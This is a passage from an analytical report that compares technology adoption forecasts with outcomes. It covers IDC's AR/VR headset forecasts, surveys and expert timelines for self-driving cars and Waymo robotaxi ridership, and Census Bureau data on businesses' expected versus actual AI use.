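IDC knew much more than Goldman Sachs, because it had several years of shipment data and revised its forecasts regularly. In March 2022, after a record year, IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* predicted annual shipments of more than 50 million by 2026. IDC (2022) lowered the forecast to 35.1 million that December. The growth rate in IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023 but Strong Growth Forecast* (2023) implied about 24 million.

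By June 2025, IDC's *AR/VR Market Rebounds with 18.1% Growth in Latest Quarter* (2025) forecast a 12 percent fall that year, then 87 percent growth in 2026, enough to pass the 2021 record. After the second quarter of 2026, IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* put that year's growth at 9.5 percent, which would raise the total from 5.5 million to about 6 million.

| Date of forecast | Growth expected next | Average yearly growth expected in the longer run | Shipments in 2026 |
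|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 46.9% in 2022 | 35.1% to 2026 | More than 50 million |
| December 2022 | 31.5% in 2023 | More than 30% to 2026 | 35.1 million |
| March 2023 | 14% in 2023 | 32.6% to 2027 | About 24 million (implied) |
| June 2025 | 87% in 2026 | 38.6% to 2029 | More than 11.2 million |
| After mid-2026 | 9.5% in 2026, 78.6% in 2027 | 38.4% to 2030 | About 6 million (calculated) |

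Headset shipments fell in 2022 and 2023, grew by 10 percent in 2024, and fell again in 2025. After each disappointment, IDC lowered the starting point of its forecast and pushed the strong growth to a later date, but it kept predicting long-run growth of more than 30 percent a year. Its latest forecast follows the same pattern, with a modest year now and a 79 percent rise the year after.

A no-change forecast made in March 2022 would have been much more accurate than IDC's. It would have put 2026 shipments at 11.2 million, about 5 million too high, while IDC's forecast was at least 44 million too high, giving it a skill score of about −7.5. This is only one forecast, and 2026 isn't quite over, but no plausible result for the final months would change the conclusion.

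IDC attributed its revisions to a weak economy and rising prices in 2022, delayed launches and American tariffs in 2025, and the cost of memory chips in 2026. All of these probably did reduce sales, but a long-range forecast should allow for something going wrong in most years, even if nobody can predict what. Revisions to short-range forecasts were more useful. In December 2024, IDC's *Meta Sets the Bar in AR/VR, but Competition is Gearing Up* (2024) predicted shipments of 7.7 million mixed reality headsets in 2025. Six months later IDC had cut this to 3.3 million, which was close to the actual number.

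### Headsets in drawers

Sales and ownership also overstate adoption if adoption means use. According to leaked figures, Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets by early 2023, but the Quest had only 6.37 million monthly active users in October 2022. UploadVR takes the gap between the two numbers as a sign of how many headsets end up unused.

Dividing the number of users by the number of headsets sold gives about 32 percent, but this isn't the share of headsets in use. The sales figure is a few months newer and includes the Christmas season. Some people had replaced an older Quest, which lowers the ratio, and some headsets had several users, which raises it.

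Other internal documents showed that more than half of Quest headsets were not in use six months after purchase, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Media Leader's *Meta’s Horizon Worlds experience ‘underperforming’*. *Mark Zuckerberg’s metaverse is getting slammed in internal documents* (Mollman, 2022) adds that the share of buyers who kept using their headset had fallen in each of the previous three years. Meta's head of VR told employees that the company had to improve "growth and retention and resurrection", according to Road to VR's *Meta Has Sold Nearly 20 Million Quest Headsets, But Retention Struggles Remain*.

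Surveys of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler show how much the definition of adoption matters. In spring 2023, 29 percent owned a VR device. Of these owners, 14 percent used it weekly and 4 percent daily, according to Tech Newsday's *Virtual Reality struggles to catch on with American teens, survey finds* (2023). The adoption rate among all teenagers was therefore 29 percent measured by ownership, about 4 or 5 percent by weekly use, and about 1 percent by daily use.

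The same surveys allow another rough comparison of plans with purchases. In 2022, 26 percent of teenagers owned a headset and 9 percent of the others planned to buy one, according to PC Gamer's *Teens are split on the metaverse, most barely use VR headsets*. Those planners made up about 7 percent of all teenagers, but ownership rose by only 3 points over the next year. The ratio of that increase to the share who had planned to buy is close to the 43 percent in the Parks data. Nearly all the same complications apply, and rounding could change the ratio considerably, so the similarity does not justify using 43 percent as a conversion factor.

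Use of Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, also fell short of the company's plans. Meta wanted 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022 but lowered the goal to 280,000 when the actual number was below 200,000. Most visitors did not return after their first month.

### Do smart glasses count?

While headset sales fell, sales of smart glasses grew quickly. Most of these look like ordinary glasses and contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, but no display. In September 2025 IDC began including smart glasses in its headline figure, and its forecast for 2025 changed from a 12 percent decline, published three months earlier, to 39.2 percent growth. The forecast rose because the total covered more products, not because headsets had recovered.

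Final figures show that the XR market grew 44.4 percent in 2025. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, attribute the growth mainly to smart glasses. Shipments of Meta's Quest headsets fell 42.3 percent. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* shows the same split, with VR headsets down 28 percent and AR smart glasses up 108 percent.

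Glasses without a display are a poor match for forecasts of a boom in "VR and AR", because they show the wearer neither a virtual world nor an augmented one. Goldman Sachs expected VR and AR software revenue to come from video games, live events, engineering and other uses that mostly need a screen. A forecaster could still argue, with some justification, that the glasses count because people have begun wearing computers on their faces. Meta sees the glasses as a step towards true AR, and forecasters can't be expected to know what a product will look like in ten years.

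Whether smart glasses count as headsets makes no practical difference to Goldman Sachs' forecast. Including every pair raises the 2025 total to about 14.5 million, only 12 percent of the 125 million forecast. The definition matters more for forecasts that came closer. IDC predicted in June 2025 that shipments would pass 11.2 million in 2026, and by its original definition they will reach only about half that. If display-less glasses are included, IDC's growth forecasts imply nearly 20 million, and the prediction would be correct.

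Sometimes it is fairer to compare a forecast with a broader count. In September 2022, IDC (2022) predicted shipments of 4.1 million AR headsets in 2026. IDC's current AR category made up only 1.9 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, which would be about 0.1 million devices over a full year. But IDC has since created a separate category, called extended reality, for glasses that mirror a phone's screen or show simple information. Rokid, one of the largest AR manufacturers in 2022, now has 6.6 percent of the whole market, more than the entire AR category, so most of its products must be counted elsewhere. Adding the extended reality glasses brings the 2026 total to about 3.2 million. By that count, the forecast was too high by a little over a quarter.

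Rokid's glasses were already AR devices when IDC made that forecast. Display-less glasses also existed when IDC predicted a record for 2026, but IDC left them out.

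## Self-driving cars: buyers, the public and industry experts

Weak sales were a fair sign of weak demand for VR headsets, which anyone could buy, but not for self-driving cars, which were mostly unavailable. Between 2018 and 2025, the years of Gallup's two polls on the subject, no company sold the American public a car that could drive itself without supervision. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, ran in only a few cities. A forecast could therefore fail because the cars didn't arrive or because people didn't want them, and only the second failure counts against a survey of buyers.

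Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in some situations, such as traffic jams, but the driver must take over when asked. Level 4 cars, such as today's robotaxis, don't need anyone ready to take over, but they work only in certain areas or conditions.

### Plans to own a car or take a ride

The share of Americans who would own or lease a driverless car stayed at 19 percent between Gallup's two polls, even though more Americans expected such cars to be common soon. The wording of the ownership question partly explains why the share didn't rise. James reports that Gallup asked what people would do if the technology became widely available in the next 20 years. Respondents could take availability for granted, so news that the cars were coming sooner gave them little reason to change their answer.

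To turn such an answer into a forecast, an analyst also needs the probability that the cars will be available, which the question does not cover. As in Elton's videotex example, the actual figure for a given year would probably be close to either 19 percent or zero.

Nobody can check the 19 percent against behaviour, because the question as reported gave no price and the 20 years that respondents considered in 2025 won't end until 2045. Actual ownership was practically zero, but that doesn't show an overestimate, because none of the respondents had yet had a chance to follow through.

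A proper test may be a long way off. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expects only around 4 percent of new personal cars sold by 2035 to have Level 4 capabilities. If that is right, nearly all new-car buyers will end up with something else, whatever they told Gallup. The forecast reflects demand as well as supply. The Forum expects Level 2 systems to dominate partly because they are more cost-effective, which is also a judgement about what buyers will pay for.

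Meanwhile, Americans became more doubtful about the safety of driverless cars. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars rose from 47 percent in 2018 to 58 percent in 2025, and the share who favoured all or mostly driverless ones fell from 28 to 19 percent. Intentions to own a self-driving car didn't fall as well. Either those intentions depend mainly on things other than views about safety, or rising interest among some people offset rising worry among others.

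Gallup's question also leaves out robotaxis, which are how most people will first use the technology. In 2025, 73 percent preferred to own a car that they drive themselves, but these people could still take a robotaxi home from a bar. In a survey by Motional (2021), a robotaxi developer, more than a third of Americans were willing to use one when available. That is nearly twice the share in Gallup's polls who would own a driverless car, though Motional has an interest in a high number.

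Earlier research had found similarly mixed feelings. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, by Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, reviews several surveys, including a 2014 survey by Schoettle and Sivak of the University of Michigan. People welcomed the prospect of fewer accidents and lower emissions but worried about security, privacy and legal liability. These worries would probably matter more to someone deciding whether to buy a car than to someone deciding whether to try a single ride, which requires little commitment.

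### When the public expected driverless cars

Bazilinskyy and colleagues instead asked people by what year they expected most cars in their own country to be able to drive themselves completely. They included the question in 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019, and 18,970 people in 128 countries gave a usable answer. The median answer was 2030. A quarter of respondents chose 2025 or earlier, and another quarter chose 2050 or later.

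The median hardly moved in four and a half years, but the optimistic answers did.

| Surveys | Answered 2020 | Answered 2030 | Median year | Year by which the most optimistic quarter expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 (seven) | 15–22% | 16–20% | 2030 | 2020–2025 |
| 2017 (five) | 9–14% | 18–22% | 2030–2035 | 2025 |
| 2018 to January 2019 (three) | 3–5% | 22–26% | 2030–2035 | 2030 |

Respondents strongly preferred years ending in zero. In 2014 the year 2020 was still far enough away to seem plausible, but by the end of 2018 it was obviously too soon, and many optimists seem to have switched to the next round number. The mix of countries also changed, with Venezuela's share of respondents rising from 2 to 41 percent, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that the 2020 answer became rarer within individual countries too.

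Individuals often changed their answers. Of 5,237 people who gave a year in more than one survey, 39 percent switched to a later year, 35 percent switched to an earlier one and only 25 percent gave the same one. The correlation between their first and last answers was 0.49. Many had probably never thought about the question and picked a year on the spot.

The people who answered 2020 were wrong, and those who answered 2030 almost certainly will be. New equipment takes a long time to spread through the cars on the road. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, came onto the market in 1995 and took 20 years to reach most registered vehicles in the United States. Ordinary dealers still weren't selling fully automated cars in 2025, which left only five years for the technology to reach most cars by 2030.

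Specialists gave later dates than the public, or the same date for a much easier milestone. In a 2014 survey of 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles, the median respondent expected fully automated driving to reach the American market in 2030, the year by which the public expected most cars to have it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also put their question to students and staff at a technical university in the Netherlands, whose median answer was 2040, compared with 2028 among Dutch respondents to the online surveys. The university group had only 38 members, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

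Unclear wording may explain some of the public's optimism. Most of the 15 surveys didn't define fully automatic driving, and some respondents may have been thinking of systems like Tesla's Autopilot, which a driver must supervise. People who had heard of Autopilot or Google's driverless car gave earlier dates than people who hadn't. Publicity could explain this difference by making the technology seem closer than it was, and even a sample of 18,970 doesn't average out an error that so many respondents share.

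### How far the experts' dates moved

Carmakers' forecasts for their own products were little better. Nissan announced in 2013 that it would have fully automated vehicles in 2020, then changed the date to 2022. BMW predicted in 2016 that its first fully automated cars would be in production by 2021, but the model it later presented for that year still had a steering wheel. Ford also promised a fully autonomous vehicle for 2021, but in 2019 its chief executive admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles".

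These companies had products to promote, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that their predictions may reflect this. Anonymous surveys should reduce the problem. The consultancy McKinsey has run three such surveys of people who work in the industry, described in *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* (2021), *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* (2023) and *Where to next?* (January 2025).

| Predicted event | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | January 2025 survey | Move from 2021 to 2023 | Move from 2023 to 2025 |
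|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 | Up to 4 years | 0 or 1 year |
| Driverless trucks commercially viable | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 | Up to 5 years | 1 year, counted from 2031 |
| Level 4 urban driving in private cars, first pilots | – | 2030 | 2032 | – | 2 years |
| McKinsey's average across uses | – | – | – | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |

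Every date in the table stayed the same or moved later. The 75 executives in the 2021 survey also expected private cars to be capable of Level 4 driving on highways by 2024 or 2025, but the feature didn't reach buyers by then. Executives from start-ups were more optimistic than those from established companies, as one would expect if people's interests affect their forecasts.

The sizes of the moves are less certain than the table suggests. "2026 or later" sets only a lower limit, so the true move may have been smaller. eeNews Europe's *study self driving taxis will be cheapest mobility option in cities*, apparently about the same survey, omits "or later" and reports that the experts expected widely available robotaxis in 2026. McKinsey's own articles give different dates for the 2023 survey. The article from that year puts robotaxis at large scale "by 2030", while the later one gives the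 2023 prediction as 2029.

The experts also came to expect less automation in private cars. In 2023, 52 percent expected the mass market to move towards Level 3 or higher. In January 2025 only 39 percent did, while 49 percent expected the market to centre on an enhanced form of Level 2 by 2035. A forecaster who tracked only the predicted dates would have missed that many experts now saw higher automation in private cars as a niche product.

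### A correction for dates that keep receding

If experts' dates keep moving back, a forecaster can try to extrapolate the movement. Suppose that experts put a technology *D* years away, and that their predicted date slips by *s* years with each year that passes. (This *s* is unrelated to the adoption rate among non-intenders, for which earlier equations used the same letter.) After *t* years, the predicted date lies *D* + *s*·*t* years after the starting point. The technology arrives when that date is the present:

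*t* = *D* + *s*·*t*, and therefore *t* = *D* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the date experts predict slips by *s* years each year, it gets only 1 − *s* years closer each year. With a slip of half a year per year, the wait is twice as long as the experts say.

In January 2025 the experts expected robotaxis at large scale in 2030, so *D* is 5. In the summer of 2023 they had expected them in 2029, according to McKinsey's later article. The date slipped by one year in about a year and a half, so *s* is roughly 0.67. The corrected wait is 5 ÷ 0.33, or about 15 years, which moves the date to 2040.

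A small change in *s* can shift this result by decades.

| Slip per year (*s*) | Wait if *D* is 5 years | Arrival, counting from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 2030 |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 2035 |
| 0.67 | 15 years | 2040 |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 2050 |
| 0.9 | 50 years | 2075 |
| 1 or more | No arrival | Never |

The wait *t* increases with *s* at a rate of *D* ÷ (1 − *s*)², which grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. In the table, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds two and a half years to the wait, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 25 years.

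McKinsey's surveys don't determine *s* nearly well enough to choose a row. If the date experts gave in 2023 was 2030, as that year's article reports, the date didn't slip and the answer stays at 2030. If the forecaster starts from 2026, the earliest date in the 2021 survey, the date slipped by four years in less than four years, and the formula gives no arrival date. Rounding alone could make *s* almost as uncertain. The experts' dates are whole years, so an apparent slip of one year could be a real slip of anywhere from almost nothing to almost two years. Over a year and a half, that puts *s* between 0 and 1.3.

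The public's answers pose the same problem. In the surveys by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the median predicted date barely slipped between 2014 and 2018, but the date predicted by the most optimistic quarter of respondents slipped by more than four years.

The formula also assumes that the slip stays constant, which is unlikely once a technology is in use. Robotaxi companies can see what it costs to open in another city, so they have better evidence for their estimates than a company that has yet to build a working vehicle. Experts' cost estimates showed this pattern between McKinsey's last two surveys, rising only slightly for robotaxis but by 50 to 60 percent for driverless trucks, which were further from the market. Extrapolating the old slip could therefore make the forecast for robotaxis too late.

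For private cars, the correction would have been too small. Between August 2013 and November 2017, Nissan moved its date from 2020 to 2022, a slip of about 0.47 years per year, so each passing year brought the date only about 0.53 years closer. In November 2017 the start of 2022 was a little over four years away, and dividing by 0.53 gives about eight years, or late 2025. That would have been a better forecast than Nissan's own, but at the beginning of 2025, McKinsey's experts did not expect even the first pilots of Level 4 urban driving in private cars until 2032.

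A receding date is thus good evidence that the next date will also be too early, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. A forecaster using the formula needs several surveys with the same wording and similar respondents, and should publish the range of results for plausible values of *s*. If those values include some near 1, the formula can't supply a date.

### Robotaxi use in late 2026

While private buyers waited, robotaxis became an ordinary way to travel in some American cities. Waymo, the largest American service, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By late October it operated in 15 American cities, with 15 more listed as next, and in November *What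 California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) put its rides at more than half a million a week.

Companies other than Waymo add substantially to the worldwide total of robotaxi rides. Around the end of 2025, McKinsey counted more than 450,000 commercial rides a week in the United States and more than 250,000 in China. Waymo appears to have provided most of the American rides, based on its own figures.

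Whether this fulfils the 2021 prediction of robotaxis at scale in "2026 or later" depends on what "at scale" means. Half a million rides a week is a large business, but even if each ride had carried a different person, only about one American in 700 would have used Waymo in a given week. The experts' definition did not settle the question, since in January 2025 they still expected large-scale use to be five years away.

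In 2021, half of Motional's respondents expected driverless vehicles to be available in their communities within five years. In 2026, most Americans still live outside the 15 cities that Waymo serves. The public was again too optimistic, but less so than the people who had expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020. People seem to have given more reasonable answers when asked about a service in their own community than when asked about most of the cars in a country.

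Even Waymo's plans for the current year look too ambitious. In February 2026 it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 new cities that year, including London and Tokyo. Between then and late October it added at most nine American cities. Some of the planned expansion may have meant testing instead of carrying passengers, and two months remained, but Waymo had probably misjudged a schedule it controlled, less than a year ahead.

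### Did reluctant people ride once they could?

If people who reject driverless cars in surveys start using them when a service opens nearby, surveys taken beforehand will underestimate use. The best test is to question the same residents before and after a launch and compare their answers with the rides they take. Gallup's 2025 poll offers weaker evidence. Ten percent of adults said they had ridden in a driverless car, and these riders seemed more likely than others to say they would own one, to consider the cars safe and to expect them to be common soon.

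Riding may have made these people more enthusiastic, but enthusiastic people are also the most likely to try a new service, and a single poll can't separate the two explanations. Riders were more often men, college graduates, people with higher incomes, and city or suburban residents. Several of these groups were also more willing than average to own a driverless car, so some of the difference could have existed before anyone took a ride.

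The 10 percent figure is hard to believe. It amounts to more than 25 million adults, but Waymo had completed only a little over 20 million rides in total by February 2026, four months after the poll. Several people can share a ride, and some respondents may have used another company's service, but regular customers account for many rides each. Many respondents probably counted trips in cars that a driver was supervising, the same confusion that Bazilinskyy and colleagues suspected in their surveys. The opinions of Gallup's "riders" may therefore include those of many people who had never been in a robotaxi.

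Records from Waymo's launches show that many people who express interest do follow through. In Dallas, the company carried nearly 150,000 riders from its interest list between February and August 2026, before it opened the service to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). That is roughly one rider for every nine of the city's about 1.3 million residents, although some riders will have come from the suburbs. Everyone on the list had asked to join, so the figure doesn't cover people who had said they would never get in. A follow-through rate also can't be calculated without the length of the list.

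### Which errors were about supply and which about demand

Both demand and the company's capacity limit the number of rides in a city. When a company rations access, ridership gives only a minimum for demand. Low ridership then can't show that a survey overstated willingness to ride, because some of the people who said yes are still waiting for access.

For most of the period these surveys cover, supply was smaller than demand. Waymo admitted people gradually in several cities besides Dallas. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa when Waymo began letting them in. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa were open to everyone, after hundreds of thousands of people had ridden there.

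The public's error about 2020 and the experts' slipping dates were therefore mostly errors about supply. Greater demand wouldn't have given Nissan or Ford a working self-driving car in 2021. The experts knew that supply was the difficulty. In McKinsey's 2021 survey, 60 percent named regulation as the greatest bottleneck, and they cited lack of consumer demand least. In 2023 about 60 percent still named regulation, and in January 2025 the experts ranked high costs first. They identified the obstacles but underestimated how long they would take to overcome. Their estimates of the necessary investment also rose by 30 to 100 percent between the first two surveys.

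Supply can also shrink after a launch. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Forecasters could hardly have predicted either suspension from a poll of passengers, and experts estimating a timeline could have allowed for them only as a general risk.

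Demand has begun to matter more in California, which provides roughly 70 percent of Waymo's rides. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the company's cars drove 18 percent more miles there but provided 3 percent fewer rides, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, moved cars into new areas, or positioned them badly while freeway service was only partly back.

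The monthly figures suggest that both supply and demand limited ridership. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September, after freeway trips had gradually returned. Customers may have stayed away because the service was slower without freeways, which would mean that a limit on supply was reducing demand. But September's weekly average was only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April, despite a larger fleet. Hubbard concludes that Waymo is still growing in California, though only modestly since the spring.

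Taking a taxi is a different decision from buying a car, so this doesn't show whether Gallup's 19 percent is right. But researchers can now test surveys of willingness to ride in cities where anyone can order a robotaxi. Waymo's expansion should make the test more demanding. The company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its present fleet provides about 125 rides per car each week. To keep 20,000 cars equally busy, it would need passengers for about 2.5 million rides a week.

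## AI use in American businesses: six-month expectations checked against outcomes

Most American firms can start using AI within a day, so limited supply explains much less of the error in forecasts than it did for self-driving cars. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) also provides both the forecasts and the outcomes. Since September 2023, it has asked firms about their current use of AI and the use they expect in six months.

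### The sample and the questions

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees each year and divides it into six panels. Every two weeks it sends the questionnaire to a different panel of about 200,000 firms, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks. The bureau replaces the whole sample after a year. The results are percentages of firms, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a large bank.

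The survey is voluntary. About 16 percent of firms responded in the winter of 2023–24 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024), and around 10 percent did two years later (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Such low rates could bias the results, but only two of the 24 regular questions are about AI, so interest in AI probably has little effect on who responds.

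Until autumn 2025, the question about the previous two weeks was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question about the next six months was "do you think this business will be using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods ..." Respondents could answer yes, no or "do not know".

The two questions cover different lengths of time. If a firm expects to use AI within six months, tries it in March and gives it up in May, its prediction was correct, but it counts as a non-user in June. This makes expectations look somewhat too high, even if every firm predicts correctly.

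### Expected use and actual use six months later

The early figures in the table below come from Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper. The 2025 figures come from three sources: the Federal Reserve note cited earlier, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026); the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026); and ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. The later rows use averages of the bureau's national results since November 2025, which Kent Applied lists in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

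Two of the usage figures are estimates. Allen reports that AI use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.7 percent in September 2024. The figure for the end of 2024 is interpolated from the rates for those two months.

| When firms answered | Question about AI use | Use at the time | Expected use | Use six months later | Forecast minus outcome |
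|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | In producing goods or services | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | +0.9 points |
| February 2024 | In producing goods or services | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | +0.9 points |
| End of 2024 | In producing goods or services | About 7% | 9.2% | About 9% | About 0 |
| September 2025 | In producing goods or services | About 10% | About 14% | No comparable figure | – |
| November and December 2025 | In any business function | 17.5% | About 21% | 20.9% | About 0 |
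| November 2025 to January 2026 | In any business function | 17.9% | 22% | 21.1% | +0.9 points |
| February to April 2026 | In any business function | 19.0% | At most 23% | 23.9% | −0.9 points or lower |

The outcome in the first row is from the end of February 2024, slightly less than six months after the forecast. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports almost the same starting point from another survey in autumn 2023, with 3.8 percent of firms using AI and 6.5 percent planning to.

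The two rows for the winter of 2025–26 overlap, and rounding may explain much of the difference between them. If the unrounded expected rates were 21.4 and 21.5 percent, both forecasts were about half a point too high. The 22 percent figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, whose abstract dates it to November 2025 through January 2026, but a summary by the same researchers presents it as a forecast made in April for the autumn of 2026. If the summary is right, the forecast was about two points too low rather than too high.

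For early 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau gives firms' expected use only as the range of 20 to 23 percent mentioned earlier. The top of that range was about one percentage point below actual use. Firms' expectations had been too high or about right for the previous two years, but adoption exceeded them in 2026. Use had reached 25 percent by the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

The first forecast looks more accurate when firms are weighted by their number of workers. In September 2023, firms that used AI employed about 4.5 percent of workers, and firms that expected to use it within six months employed about 10 percent. By the end of February 2024, the share of workers at firms using AI was nearly 9 percent. About four-fifths of the expected growth had occurred, compared with two-thirds when each firm counts equally.

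### The learning curve that Highfill and Samuels found

In July 2026, Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, published a similar comparison, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at close to the expected rate. They call this a learning curve. The Bureau adds that businesses may be getting better at anticipating their use of AI, but that confirming this would take a longer data series.

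The bureau reports an average error of up to two percentage points, which is larger than any national error in the table. Accuracy varied greatly between industries, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the national total. A two-point error would have been more than half of actual use in September 2023, but less than a tenth by late 2026.

In the winter of 2023–24, 6.9 percent of finance and insurance firms used AI, and Bonney and colleagues found that firms in the industry expected this to rise by 3.3 percentage points within six months. Allen's growth figures imply that use was only about 7.3 percent in September 2024, but it rose by 9.3 points over the following year. The firms were right to expect a large increase, but they expected it too soon. TechInformed reports that by the end of 2025, finance and professional services firms were instead underestimating how much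 their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026.

For the first forecast, TechInformed reports expected national growth of over a quarter and actual growth of 14 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's figures in the table, which imply expected growth of 70 percent and actual growth of 46 percent. Highfill and Samuels may have weighted industries differently or averaged over different surveys. Growth fell short of expectations in both sets of figures, reaching at most 56 percent of expected growth in TechInformed's and 65 percent in the Census Bureau's.

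Allen's finding that use in mid-2025 was in line with plans is compatible with an earlier period of faster growth than expected, because Allen checked only the forecast from the beginning of 2025, while Highfill and Samuels followed the whole series. The faster period probably came just before that forecast. In February 2024, 6.6 percent of firms expected to use AI, and expectations did not start to climb until August. Use was about 7 percent at the end of the year, so it had probably passed what firms expected in the summer. By January 2025 firms had raised their expectations to about 9 percent, which is the forecast Allen found to be accurate.

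Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. They compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later economic data for their industries. Industries where many firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services had faster productivity growth. But where firms wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly. The industry data were too coarse to show what happened at individual firms, but they are no reason to assume that firms predict the effects of AI as well as they predict whether they will use it.

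### Scores for level and change

The BTOS predicted the level of AI use well, with national errors of about one percentage point or less. The next table also scores its predictions of the change in use, with the measures introduced at the start. It excludes the overlapping forecast from November 2025 to January 2026.

| When firms answered | Expected change | Actual change | Error as a share of the actual change | Skill against no change | Skill against the trend |
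|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | +2.6 points | +1.7 points | 53% | 0.5 | No earlier data |
| February 2024 | +1.2 points | +0.3 points | About 300% | About −2 | 0.4 |
| End of 2024 | +2.2 points | About +2 points | About 10% | About 0.9 | About 0.75 |
| November and December 2025 | +3.5 points | +3.4 points | Under 20% | 0.8 or more | 0.6 or more |
| February to April 2026 | At most +4.0 points | +4.9 points | 18% or more | At most 0.8 | At most 0.6 |

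The February 2024 forecast was the clear failure. Firms expected another 1.2 points of growth, but use hardly changed, so the no-change forecast was much better. Chance may explain part of the error, because the starting figure of 5.4 percent comes from a single survey. Starting from 5.0 percent, the average over the preceding months, raises the skill score from about −2 to about −0.3, but the no-change forecast is still better. The trend forecast did worse than the survey because it assumed that the rapid growth of the previous five months would continue.

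The trend forecast from the end of 2024 extends the growth over all of that year and gives AI use of about 8.2 percent by mid-2025. The survey was closer to the outcome, but how much closer is uncertain because the starting level and the outcome are both approximate.

There is no earlier trend, measured with the same question wording, to compare with the forecast from late 2025. A forecaster could instead have used the previous year's growth of 3.9 percentage points. Adding half of that gives 19.5 percent, while applying the equivalent six-month percentage growth gives 22.7 percent. The survey's forecast of about 21 percent was closer than either to the outcome of 20.9 percent.

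AI use again grew faster after spring 2026 than in the months before. Extending the trend from late 2025 to that spring gives a forecast of about 21.8 percent for the autumn, which was roughly two points too low. Firms' expectations were more accurate than this forecast if they were near the top of the published range, but not if they were below 21.8 percent.

Across the first four forecasts, the survey's average error was about half a point, compared with 1.85 points for the no-change forecast, which gives a skill of roughly 0.7. This is a good score, but the no-change forecast is easy to beat while a technology is spreading.

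### Whether expectations lead adoption

A survey would be more valuable if forecasters could use it to predict a change in the trend. Goldschlag observes that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to increase in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its existing trend. Actual use began to rise faster about six months later, in early 2025. Goldschlag concludes that firms correctly anticipated the acceleration.

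Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, dates the turning point in actual use much earlier. Poleg fitted two connected straight lines to the BTOS figures and estimated from the data where they met. In the best fit, they met around 25 August 2024, and growth increased from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. If that date is right, expectations and use accelerated together, so the survey gave no advance warning.

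Poleg describes the result as exploratory, and the date should be treated as approximate. The method produces an exact turning point even if growth picked up gradually. Two straight lines also can't capture the slowdown before the acceleration, when use rose by 1.7 points in the five months to February 2024 and then by only about 0.3 points until September. Goldschlag's date is also imprecise, because it comes from looking at a chart of noisy figures.

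Both August dates also coincide with the Census Bureau's switch to a new sample of firms on 12 August 2024. If that sample contained more firms interested in AI, expected use could have jumped without any firm changing its plans. But a change of sample would explain a single jump better than a rise that lasted more than a year and continued after the bureau replaced the sample again in July 2025.

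Another test is whether a larger gap between expected and current use precedes faster growth. In the four forecasts with a known expected rate, the smallest gap (1.2 points) preceded the smallest increase, and the largest gap (3.5 points) preceded the largest. The middle two were in reverse order, by a small margin. However, the largest gap comes from the period with the broader question, when all the figures were higher.

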